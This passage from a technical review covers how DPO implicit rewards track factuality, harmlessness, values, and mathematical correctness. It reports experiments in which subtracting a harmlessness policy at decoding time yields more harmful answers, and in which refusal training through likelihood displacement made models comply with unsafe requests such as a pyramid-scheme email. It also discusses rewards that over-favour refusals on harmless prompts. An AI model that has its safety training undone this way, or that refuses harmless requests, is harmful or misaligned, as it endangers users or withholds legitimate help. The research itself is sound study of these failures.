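The confidence labels are further from factuality, because they measure how consistently the model answers. If the model repeats a popular misconception 20 times out of 20, the misconception gets the highest possible score. Tian and colleagues warn that a badly phrased question can also give a true claim a low score. Asked what Yo-Yo Ma plays, for example, the model might split its answers between the cello and basketball. On medical questions, DPO with these labels raised Llama-1's false claims from 6.3 to 6.9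 per answer, although its true claims rose more.

Work since 2025 has concentrated on what the labels capture besides accuracy. Deleting false statements shortens an answer, so accurate answers tend to be shorter. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that models trained with DPO pick up this pattern and give much shorter answers. It therefore used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10 per cent and whose accuracy differed by more than 10 points, which left 3,700 pairs. Ordinary DPO also rewards any false sentences in a chosen answer. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by having a model check each sentence, then training only on the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

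Two papers start from less reliable labels. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) takes ordinary preference pairs, in which the chosen answer is sometimes the less factual one, and uses yes-or-no factuality labels to correct those pairs. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) labels pairs of summaries by combining several automatic metrics. Consistency with a source document is different from factuality, because a consistent summary can repeat the source's errors.

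### Separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness

People can judge harmlessness separately from helpfulness, although software can't check it against an encyclopedia. BeaverTails, a dataset of answers to mostly risky questions, has separate labels for which answer is better and which is safer. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses 10,000 of its comparisons to develop multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which trains a policy for any chosen weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness.

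MODPO first learns a harmlessness reward h from the safety labels. In the version that Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, h is itself an implicit reward, read off a policy trained only for harmlessness. MODPO then trains a new policy on the helpfulness labels with this loss, where w is the weight on helpfulness and r̂ is the new policy's implicit reward:

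$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) - (1-w)(h_w - h_l)}{w}\right)\right]$$

The fraction takes the policy's margin, subtracts the harmlessness share and rescales the rest, which must then predict which answer is more helpful. At the optimum, r̂ therefore equals w times helpfulness plus (1 − w) times harmlessness, up to the usual offset. Suppose w is 0.5 and the more helpful answer leads by 1 on helpfulness but trails by 2 on harmlessness. The policy's margin should then be 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, which favours the answer labelled less helpful. Anyone who also has h can recover the helpfulness lead as (−0.5 + 1)/0.5 = 1, but the mixed reward alone is not enough.

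To test the method, Zhou and colleagues relabelled the pairs with two pretrained reward models, so that they could score the resulting policies with the same rewards. As they varied w, the policies traded helpfulness for harmlessness more efficiently than two simpler approaches did: averaging the parameters of a helpful and a harmless DPO policy, and training on both sets of labels at once with weighted losses. This suggests that h carried some information about harmlessness, since changing its weight should not otherwise have produced the trade-off. But Zhou and colleagues relied on automatic judges throughout. A model can also be harmless simply by refusing to reply, as they note, so a reward that detected refusals might have done nearly as well as h.

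Shi and colleagues trained one DPO policy on the "better" labels and another on the "safer" ones, then combined them while generating text, with no further training. Their method adds each policy's log ratio to the reference model's log probability, in proportion to its weight. If the weights sum to 1, the reference model cancels out:

$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + w_1 \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + w_2 \log\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} = w_1 \log \pi_1 + w_2 \log \pi_2$$

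At each step the method picks the token with the highest combined score. Weights may be negative, so if the second log ratio means harmlessness, subtracting it should produce harmful answers. Off-the-shelf reward models scored the answers, giving higher numbers to more helpful or more harmless ones.

| Weight on the harmlessness policy | Harmlessness score | Weight on the helpfulness policy | Helpfulness score |
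|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.3 | 1 | 7.3 |
| −1 | −12.0 | 2 | 7.5 |
| −2 | −13.5 | 3 | 8.6 |
| −3 | −13.8 | 4 | 8.7 |
| −4 | −14.9 | 5 | 7.5 |

The answers became more harmful but were still recognisable as answers. Combining the two policies' parameters with weights of 5 and −4 instead produced one word repeated over and over. This experiment is better evidence than a benchmark score because Shi and colleagues changed the log ratio's weight and saw the behaviour change.

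However, this test mixes two effects. The weights must sum to 1, so each step down the table also increases the weight on the helpfulness log ratio, and on risky questions a strong push towards helpfulness may cause harm by itself. Holding the helpfulness weight at 1 while subtracting the harmlessness log ratio would separate the two effects, but the reference model would then remain in the formula.

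### One adapter for each value or emotion

If single-quality labels give the reward a meaning that holds beyond the training data, a policy trained on statements about a value should also apply that value in other contexts. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested this on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, achievement and conformity. They wrote 594 statements endorsing the values and had a language model write an opposing version of each. For every value, they trained a separate DPO adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. The chosen statement was the opposing one for the target value and the endorsing one for the other nine.

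They then gave the adapted models 2,838 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had marked which verdict a person less committed to the value would lean towards. For instance, it would count as a gain if a model trained against security sided more often with a friend who had asked for a risky loan. On a scale where zero means no net movement, the averages were 1.1 for Falcon3, 0.3 for Qwen3 and −3.6 for Llama 3.1, which on balance moved the wrong way. Supervised fine-tuning on numerical ratings of the same statements gave 5.1, 18.5 and 10.6 respectively.

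The statements and posts can therefore contain the signal, but DPO's adapters mostly failed to transfer it. One likely reason is that the DPO pairs contrasted two ways of talking about a value. A model could fit them by learning which kinds of statement to make, which has little to do with reaching a verdict about a loan. Nie and colleagues did not examine the adapters' rewards, so this explanation is a guess.

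Similarly, a model trained to express an emotion in its writing may not report that emotion when asked. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of giving Llama 3.1 a target emotion such as anger or joy. The best DPO adapter expressed the target emotion in 58 per cent of open-ended texts, but chose it only 34 per cent of the time when asked to pick its current emotion from a list. Putting examples in the prompt instead achieved 87 and 100 per cent. The paper also found side effects across steering methods in general. Joy, for example, made models more likely to accept false premises and less careful about privacy.

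### Implicit rewards scored by category

None of these experiments scored the log ratio itself on independent pairs. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) did so for many publicly available DPO models, though most were trained on general preferences rather than a single quality. Each prompt in RewardBench comes with two answers, one of them verified as better, and a reward passes if it ranks that answer higher. Guessing scores 50 per cent.

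RewardBench's chat pairs contrast strong answers with weak ones. The "chat hard" pairs include polished answers to a slightly different question, the safety pairs involve refusals, and the reasoning pairs compare correct code and mathematics with faulty versions. The last group contains older preference test sets, including Anthropic's helpfulness data.

| Reward | Chat | Chat hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets |
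|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 70B (implicit) | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma (implicit) | 95.8 | 49.6 | 52.9 | 74.6 | 51.7 |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat (implicit) | 57.3 | 70.2 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 41.2 |
| ArmoRM 8B (explicit) | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |

The first two implicit rewards could appear to measure helpfulness almost perfectly on chat but barely at all on the older test sets. The two answers in an easy pair differ in many ways, and almost any of those differences is enough to identify the better one. In one set of harder pairs, the rejected answer was well written but addressed a similar prompt instead of the one given, and the implicit reward of Tülu 2 13B picked the right answer only 25 per cent of the time. Some explicit reward models did just as badly on that set, so the problem isn't specific to DPO.

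The safety average obscures even more, because it combines dangerous requests with harmless ones that merely contain alarming words. Qwen's reward ranked the refusal higher for 93 per cent of the dangerous requests, but ranked the helpful answer higher for only 42 per cent of the harmless ones. Zephyr Gemma's reward showed the reverse pattern, with 25 and 92 per cent, and Tülu 2 70B's did well on both, with 82 and 90 per cent.

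A reward for harmlessness alone would not get full marks here, because it should score about 50 per cent when a harmless request gets either a harmless answer or a refusal. A high score also requires rewarding helpfulness. Tülu's higher safety average is therefore evidence that its reward combines the two qualities well, while Qwen's pattern is closer to what a reward for harmlessness alone, or simply for refusals, would produce.

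A small change in the data can shift these scores considerably. Zephyr alpha and Zephyr beta differ only in how their developers filtered UltraFeedback, but alpha scored 74 per cent on safety and beta scored 61. Lambert and colleagues attribute the gap to the removal of refusals.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) repeated the comparison by category with newer models, using 1,097 tasks with four answers each. The implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B was correct on 56 per cent of both chat and writing pairs, 55 per cent of safety pairs and 54 per cent of reasoning pairs. An explicit reward model from the same family scored between 59 and 65 per cent. On picking the best of four answers, the implicit reward was correct 31 per cent of the time and the explicit one 39 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

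But these numbers don't change RewardBench's findings on harmlessness. The four answers differ in style, such as formality or detail, and the prompt determines which style is right. Zhou and Li deliberately used harmless prompts in the safety category and removed refusals, so the label there might depend on whether the user wanted a legal definition of armed robbery or an explanation for teenagers.

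On both benchmarks, implicit rewards tend to score lower than explicit ones. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) investigates this difference. Even a high score would not show how the trained policy behaves. *RewardBench 2* concludes that accuracy on such preference pairs is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training.

### How a model trained to refuse can refuse less

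DPO can leave a large gap between how a model ranks answers and how it behaves. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often, using labels about as close to harmlessness as an automatic procedure gets. They trained the models on 85 per cent of 435 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were always preferred to answers that complied, and a separate ranking model broke ties.

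DPO reduced its loss as intended, which means that the average margin in favour of the chosen answers grew. Meanwhile, the refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on the test requests. One request the models now fulfilled was for an email luring retired women into a pyramid scheme. Before training, both sampled answers to that request had been refusals.

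Razin and colleagues call the cause likelihood displacement, which means that the chosen answer loses probability even as the margin in its favour grows. An example with invented numbers and β = 0.1 shows how this can happen. An unsafe request has three possible answers, and the single preference pair consists of two refusals.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
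|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal A (chosen) | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Refusal B (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.02 | −0.30 |
| Compliance (not in the pair) | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

The loss depends only on the margin between A and B, which has grown from 0 to 0.23. Training widened the margin by making B 20 times less likely. Because A resembles B, the same adjustments also halved A's probability. Probabilities must sum to one, so the probability lost by the refusals went to the remaining answer. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.58, and the refusal rate from 80 to 22 per cent.

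In the last column, which matters most for interpreting the reward, complying now has a higher implicit reward than either refusal. The margin between A and B has the right sign, but the margin between A and compliance, the most important one for a harmlessness score, has the wrong sign.

When the chosen and rejected answers are similar, DPO can raise the score of a different answer above both of theirs, relative to where they started. A language model chooses tokens by giving each one a score, which is the inner product of the model's internal state and a fixed vector for that token. In the simplest case, with one-token answers, DPO pushes the internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. For example, suppose the vectors are points on a line from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. Training the model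 to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the state by −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5, towards agreement. This changes the score of "Never" by −0.75, "No" by −0.5 and "Yes" by +0.5. The score of "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both.

Razin and colleagues observed this when they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and after five training steps the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. The reversal of meaning was temporary, because by step 25 most of the probability had moved to "no" in lower case with a space in front. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", its probability for "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 while differently written forms of the same word gained. This kind of displacement doesn't harm the user, but it distorts the reward, because an exact string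 gets a very negative log ratio while its synonyms get positive ones.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If S⁺ is the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen answer, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected one, then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

The score is high when the model represents the two answers similarly. On UltraFeedback, the chosen answers lost more probability in each higher-scoring group of pairs, exactly as predicted. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this drop in probability.

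In the refusal experiment, both answers were refusals for more than 70 per cent of the requests. A ranking model broke these ties, and its choices may have reflected qualities other than harmlessness, but breaking the ties at random gave similar results. In theory, random labels should teach DPO no preference between equally harmless refusals, because each would win about equally often over many labels. Here each request had only one pair with one label, so DPO learned a preference even where the refusals were equally harmless.

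The problem went away when Razin and colleagues replaced the pairs. For each request, they paired a refusal with a compliant answer, using the human-labelled answers from a range of models that SORRY-Bench also includes.

| Training data | Change in log probability of chosen answers, Gemma | Change, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| Original pairs, plus a supervised loss on the chosen answer | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
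| The 5 per cent of original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose |
| Human-labelled refusal against compliance | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

With β = 0.1 and the starting model as the reference, a change of −59.2 means an average implicit reward of −5.9 for the answers that the labels favoured. The third row also had large losses of probability, but the models there refused more. A negative reward for a chosen refusal therefore does not indicate a problem by itself. The effect depends on where the lost probability goes, and nobody can tell that from the two answers in the pair.

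These were small models, and the size of the drop will differ elsewhere. Razin and colleagues note that DPO usually improves general assistants, so displacement must often be benign. But the conditions for harmful displacement are quite ordinary. If a developer is improving a model that already refuses most unsafe requests, and samples the new pairs from that model, those pairs will mostly contain two refusals.

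### What DPO changes inside the model

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of the same text. They had located neurons whose output makes toxic words more likely. DPO made the model's text less toxic but barely changed what these neurons output when active. Small changes elsewhere in the network kept them from becoming active. When Lee and colleagues amplified the inputs to a few of these neurons, the toxicity returned.

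Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) later reanalysed this effect in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, using GPT-2 medium and three larger models, up to Llama 3.1 8B. They found that bypassing toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5 to 24 per cent of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across many neurons, some of which pushed less towards toxicity while others pushed more against it. They then imitated DPO without training by shifting the neurons' activity along a direction that represents toxicity, and this reduced toxicity more than DPO had.

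That is some of the best support for a semantic reading, since it connects the training to an internal direction that researchers had identified without using the preference labels. It also limits what the reward can mean. A low implicit reward for a toxic sentence means that training made the sentence less likely, but the model still has the mechanisms for producing it.

Labels for one quality justify naming the margin after it only if the answers in the training pairs differed in that quality and nothing else, such as length or refusal, separated them just as well. For a harmlessness reward, the pairs need to include harmful answers among the rejected ones, and harmless requests for which refusing is the wrong choice. It is also necessary to score answers that appeared in no pair and count how often the trained model refuses, because the margin on the training pairs can improve while the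 results on both checks get worse.

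## Correct and incorrect mathematics

Correctness in mathematics is usually more clear-cut than harmlessness, which judges can disagree about, or factuality, whose score depends on what the encyclopedia covers. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, or check a proposed route through a network link by link. Researchers can therefore train a model on correct and incorrect solutions and test whether the log ratio tracks correctness, both for whole solutions and for their individual steps.

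### Recognising a correct answer without being able to write one

One possible explanation for the lower accuracy of implicit rewards is that the model behind them also writes answers, so it may have to learn to produce correct answers before it can recognise them. An explicit reward model only has to recognise them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* tested this explanation using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, because each leg must follow an existing link, but nobody knows a method that finds such routes quickly in every large network.

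Each prompt described a network with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. The chosen answer listed the points in an order that formed such a cycle, and the rejected answer in an order that did not. The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on these pairs, once as an implicit reward and once as an explicit one. Both versions ranked every training pair correctly. On the test pairs, the implicit reward had an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit one 0.980, averaged over three runs. But the model trained as an implicit reward generated no valid cycles, even for the networks it had trained on.

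Every answer in this experiment is an ordering of the points in the network, so tone and format cannot distinguish valid answers from invalid ones. The experiment is therefore unusually clear evidence that a log ratio can track correctness. However, the task may be easier than it sounds, because a wrong order can contain several missing links and a scorer needs to find only one.

The paper also proves that ranking answers does not require generating them. It calls a reward a verifier with margin δ if every correct answer scores at least δ higher than every incorrect answer to the same prompt. Suppose the reference model has a total probability c of giving a correct answer. One can build a verifier by multiplying the probability of each correct answer by exp(δ/β), leaving the incorrect ones alone, and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Rescaling changes every log ratio for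 the prompt by the same amount, so the gap between correct and incorrect answers is exactly δ. The new policy's chance of answering correctly is

$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) = \frac{c\,e^{\delta/\beta}}{1 - c + c\,e^{\delta/\beta}} \;\le\; c\,e^{\delta/\beta}$$

If β is 0.1, δ is 0.2 and the reference model succeeds once in a billion attempts, the new policy succeeds about seven times in a billion. It still ranks every pair correctly, because accuracy depends only on which reward is higher.

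A margin of 2.2 makes the factor exp(δ/β) about 3.5 billion, as calculated earlier, and the policy in this example would then answer correctly 78 per cent of the time. If the reference model succeeded only once in 10²⁰ attempts, the same margin would give the policy only about a one in 30 billion chance of answering correctly. The theorem guarantees only that such policies exist, but ordinary training in the experiment produced a reward that worked in much the same way. A model's failure to write correct answers is therefore no evidence that its implicit reward cannot distinguish them from incorrect ones. The paper instead attributes the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on exact wording.

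### Dividing the reward among the steps

A score for a whole solution does not show where the solution went wrong. But the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it can be split:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_{<t} is everything before it. The split is arithmetic and doesn't by itself give the parts a meaning. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) interpret the parts by treating each token as a separate decision. They show that if training reaches its ideal solution, a token's log ratio times β equals the reward for that token plus the change it makes to the value of the text so far, where value means the reward still to come. This sum is the optimal advantage from the earlier discussion of regret, applied to single tokens.

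In mathematics the reward usually depends only on the final answer. The value of a partial solution is then

$$V(y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big) \;\Big|\; y_{\le t}\Big]$$

where the average runs over the ways in which the reference model might finish it. The value of a finished solution is its reward. Each step's credit is the value after the step minus the value before it, and the credits add up to the solution's reward minus the value of the bare prompt, which is the familiar offset β log Z(x).

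Suppose a shop takes 25 per cent off a $40 shirt and then adds 10 per cent sales tax. The correct total is $33, but a model answers $22 because it makes a mistake in its second step. A right final answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The chances below are invented, and the credits follow from the formula.

| Step | Reference model's chance of a right answer after this step | Credit if β = 1 | Credit if β = 0.05 |
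|---|---|---|---|
| (Prompt only) | 60% | | |
| 1. A quarter of $40 is $10. | 80% | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| 2. $40 − $10 = $20. | 10% | −0.71 | −0.10 |
| 3. With 10 per cent tax, that makes $22. | 0% | −0.16 | −0.88 |

With β at 1, the second step gets most of the penalty, as it should. The third step is also penalized, although its arithmetic is right, because it passes up the last chance to catch the mistake. With β at 0.05, that last chance matters far more, and the third step gets almost all of the penalty. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves the general rule that the value always lies between the average reward of the possible continuations and the reward of the best one, and approaches the best as β shrinks. If one continuation in ten still reaches $33, a small β makes the value after the mistake almost as high as before it. If no continuation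 could recover, the second step would get the whole penalty at either setting.

So even ideal credits measure how a step changes the chance of a correct final answer, not whether the step is valid. A true statement can lose credit because it leads into a difficult calculation, and if a false statement doesn't affect the final answer, it can lose no credit.

Real training is not ideal, and the evidence is mixed on what the token rewards pick out. Rafailov and Hejna's team took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed "38k" to "250k" and "entry level" to "management". The token rewards of a DPO-trained model changed markedly at the altered words and little elsewhere. The team calls this a qualitative result. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a pair of answers in which DPO's rewards were nearly uniform across tokens, although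 a few wrong tokens scored lower. The tokens with the largest rewards can also change during training. In *Se-DPO* (2026), the top fifth of tokens, ranked by reward, earlier in a training run had limited overlap with the top fifth at the end.

### Training on final answers to score steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and training one normally requires a label for each step. Human labels are expensive, so many developers use an automatic method called Math-Shepherd, which samples several continuations from every step and labels the step by whether they reach the right answer. Yuan and colleagues proposed a method that needs no step labels. They train the log ratio on whole solutions marked right or wrong, then calculate each step's share of it, which they call an implicit process reward.

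The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. To test the reward, they had three models of varying ability, including Llama 3.1 8B, write 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They then used the reward to score every step and selected the solution whose lowest-scoring step had the highest score.

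| Method of choosing a solution | Right answers, average |
|---|---|
| No choice, one solution per problem | 39.1% |
| Log probability under Llama 3.1 8B before this training | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd's method on the same data | 47.8% |
| Implicit reward trained with KTO | 45.7% |
| Implicit reward trained with DPO | 50.4% |

Yuan and colleagues also estimate that Math-Shepherd's method needs 40 to 147 times as much computation as the DPO version, depending on the amount of training data. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't improve the DPO reward, though they caution that the labels were noisy.

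The second row makes the fifth harder to interpret. More than half of DPO's gain over a single solution could be had by using the probabilities that a model assigned to the solutions, without training it on these right and wrong answers. Meta had already trained that model on preferences, so it was not a naive baseline. But leaving the reference model out of the DPO reward also made little difference, so the ratio between the two models was not essential to the result.

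As with the Hamiltonian cycles, how well a model scored solutions did not match how well it solved problems. The DPO model solved 25.8 per cent of the MATH-500 problems, down from 45.2 per cent before training. The KTO model improved slightly, to 46.6 per cent, but was the worst scorer of the four implicit rewards tested.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used these step scores for reinforcement learning in a method called PRIME. One model is trained on mathematics and programming problems. A second is continually updated on whether the first model's final answers are right or wrong, and its token-level log ratios serve as extra rewards for the first. After 240 training steps with PRIME, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 41.0 per cent on seven benchmarks, against 36.9 per cent with rewards for final answers only. PRIME reached the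 same training reward in 40 per cent of the steps. With longer training, the model's average rose to 43.9 per cent, and its score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 3.3 to 26.7 per cent.

When Cui and colleagues froze the scoring model instead, its accuracy declined as the other model's solutions became less like the data the scoring model was trained on. A log ratio that tracks correctness at one point in training may therefore stop doing so later. They measured this accuracy on pairs of whole solutions, so it does not show whether the scoring model identified the faulty steps. The improvement on the benchmarks does not show this either.

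### Finding the faulty step

*ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a scorer can identify the first wrong step in a solution, or report that there is none. It computes the scorer's accuracy separately on flawed and correct solutions and takes the harmonic mean of the two (the F1 score), so a scorer that approved every solution would get zero.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran this test on two implicit models that Cui and colleagues released as EurusPRM. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports the same test on a Llama model trained with DPO. The two tests were separate, so small differences between their results mean little.

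| Scorer | Labels used in training | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM, first version (implicit) | Whole solutions | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DPO (implicit) | Whole solutions | 43.2 |
| The same, without the reference model | Whole solutions | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (explicit) | Each step, by people | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B (explicit) | Each step, where two automatic methods agreed | 73.5 |

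The implicit scores contain information about errors, but they perform much worse than explicit models trained on good step labels. They also get less accurate as the problems get harder. The Llama model scored 72.1 on primary-school problems and 26.7 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, EurusPRM found the first error in 22 per cent of flawed solutions and wrongly flagged errors in three quarters of the correct ones.

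More training data improves error detection. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small Qwen model trained in this way located 26.7 per cent of first errors after 3,200 examples and 41.5 per cent after 197,000. The scoring method has a smaller effect. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) raised an implicit model's F1 from 23.8 to 25.4 by scoring only the tokens in the current step, rather than all tokens up to that point.

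Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, attribute the misplaced penalties to summing the step scores. The training loss depends on the total for the whole solution, so lowering the score of a sound step reduces the loss just as much as lowering the score of the faulty one. The worked example suggests that a small β is another cause. Cui and Yuan's teams both set β to 0.05, a value at which the penalty can shift to the end of the solution, and Zhang and colleagues found that EurusPRM gave its lowest score to the final step in over 40 per cent of solutions. But some explicit process reward models did the same, so a small β cannot be the whole explanation.

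### Correct or merely complete

A reward trained on right and wrong solutions may also reflect whether a solution is finished. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found this problem while looking for features of good reasoning. They collected 1,000 solutions with high rewards and 1,000 with low rewards, and trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity as it processed them. The features that best distinguished the two groups sorted the solutions into clearly separated clusters.

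Much simpler methods could also tell high-reward solutions from low-reward ones. Each score below is the chance that a classifier ranks a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one, so 0.5 means guessing. A classifier that used only words and short phrases scored 0.75 on held-out solutions. Another scored 0.70 using only the solution's length, whether its reasoning section had ended and whether it contained a boxed final answer. A boxed answer appeared in 99 per cent of high-reward solutions and 69 per cent of low-reward ones. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups at all.

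Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect completeness. That may be somewhat too strong. The 0.70 had a wide margin of 0.20 either way, and the word classifier did about as well after they removed terms connected with final answers, so other differences in vocabulary must have mattered too. In any case, the clusters are poor evidence of features for sound reasoning.

The rewards in that experiment came from reinforcement learning, not a DPO log ratio, but the same confound can affect preference pairs. An answer checker marks a solution wrong if it breaks off before reaching an answer. If many rejected solutions break off, a reward that simply favors finished solutions will fit much of the data. To rule this out, researchers can pair correct solutions with wrong ones that are equally complete and similar in length. The Hamiltonian cycle pairs met this condition by design,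 but pairs sampled from a model and sorted by final answer may not meet it.

### Right answers without good reasons

A checker that looks only at the final answer also accepts solutions that reach it by bad reasoning. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that a later step can repair an earlier mistake, and that a right answer does not show that every earlier step was valid. Zhang and colleagues had people check a sample of solutions with right answers. A substantial share contained reasoning errors, and the share was larger for harder problems. On the ProcessBench solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning, the two EurusPRM models found the error 24 and 27 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the model trained on human step labels. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) describes how rewarding the final answer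 in training also reinforces the unreliable parts of the solution.

Whether such a reward can be called truthfulness depends on what truthfulness requires. If it requires only accuracy, a right answer is truthful. But people often also expect a truthful speaker to say what they have reason to believe. A student who guesses "33" gives the correct answer without a reason to believe it, while one who calculates carefully from a misprinted price has good reason to believe a wrong answer.

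The difference is sharpest when the model does not know the answer. Yuan and colleagues built each DPO pair from one right and one wrong solution. Under that rule, an admission of ignorance counts as wrong because it contains no right answer, so it can be paired with a correct guess but never with an incorrect one. The guess is therefore the preferred response in every pair that compares it with an admission of ignorance, however rarely guessing succeeds.

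## Agreeing and disagreeing answers, reworded

Every answer in the Hamiltonian cycle experiment was an ordering of the same ten numbers, so the implicit reward was never tested on correct answers in unfamiliar words. People can express the same judgement in many ways. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* therefore also tried the rewording test on a very simple meaning, agreement or disagreement with a statement.

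### Four ways to agree and four to disagree

The researchers took prompts from Persona, a dataset that asks a language model whether it agrees with a given statement, and used 80 for training and 40 for testing. They wrote four answers that agree and four that disagree, and randomly assigned each prompt one answer of each kind. They trained four small language models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, as both implicit and explicit reward models, to prefer the answers that agree. For the test, they wrote two new answers of each kind.

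| | Agreeing (chosen) | Disagreeing (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Training answers | "A truthful reply is" or "In my view, the answer is", followed by "yes" or "sure" | "Considering the statement, I say" or "My judgement:", followed by "no" or "never" |
| Reworded answers | "My response would be", followed by "certainly" or "absolutely" | "I lean toward", followed by "not really" or "nope" |

Both kinds of reward ranked every pair correctly in the original wording, even for prompts not used in training. With the reworded answers, the explicit rewards again ranked every pair correctly. The implicit rewards ranked 2.2 per cent of pairs correctly on the training prompts and 1.9 per cent on the test prompts, averaged over the four models and three runs of each. Other values of β and the learning rate gave similar results.

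The implicit reward separated the reworded answers by whether they agreed, but it preferred the wrong ones. To score 2 per cent, a reward has to rank the disagreeing answer first in 98 pairs out of 100. The paper counts a tie as half a correct answer, so a reward that had learned nothing about the new wordings and scored them all alike would get exactly 50 per cent. Reversing the sign of the implicit reward would give a nearly perfect detector of agreement for these pairs.

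### What one training step does to other answers

The paper explains the difference between the two rewards by working out how one training step on one pair changes the reward of some other answer. An explicit reward is the inner product of a weight vector u and the model's internal state after it has read the prompt and the answer. Suppose that training adjusts u and leaves the internal states alone. A step on a pair with states h_w (chosen) and h_l (rejected) adds ηg(h_w − h_l) to u, where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the reward currently gives to the wrong order. The reward of another answer, with state h̄, then changes by

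$$\Delta r = \eta\, g\, \langle \bar h,\; h_w - h_l \rangle$$

Training raises an answer's implicit reward if the model represents that answer more like the chosen one than the rejected one, whatever the answer's wording. If the model represents "certainly" much as it represents "yes", training it to prefer "yes" raises the reward of both.

For the implicit reward, the adjustable part is the set of vectors with which the model scores tokens. The change is now a sum over positions, k in the other answer and j in the training answer:

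$$\Delta \hat r \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Big[\sum_{k,j} \rho_{k,j}(y_w)\, s_{k,j}(y_w) \;-\; \sum_{k,j} \rho_{k,j}(y_l)\, s_{k,j}(y_l)\Big]$$

Here s is the similarity of the internal states just before the two tokens, so similarity still matters. But each similarity comes with a coefficient ρ, which depends on the tokens themselves. If v is the training answer and ȳ the other one,

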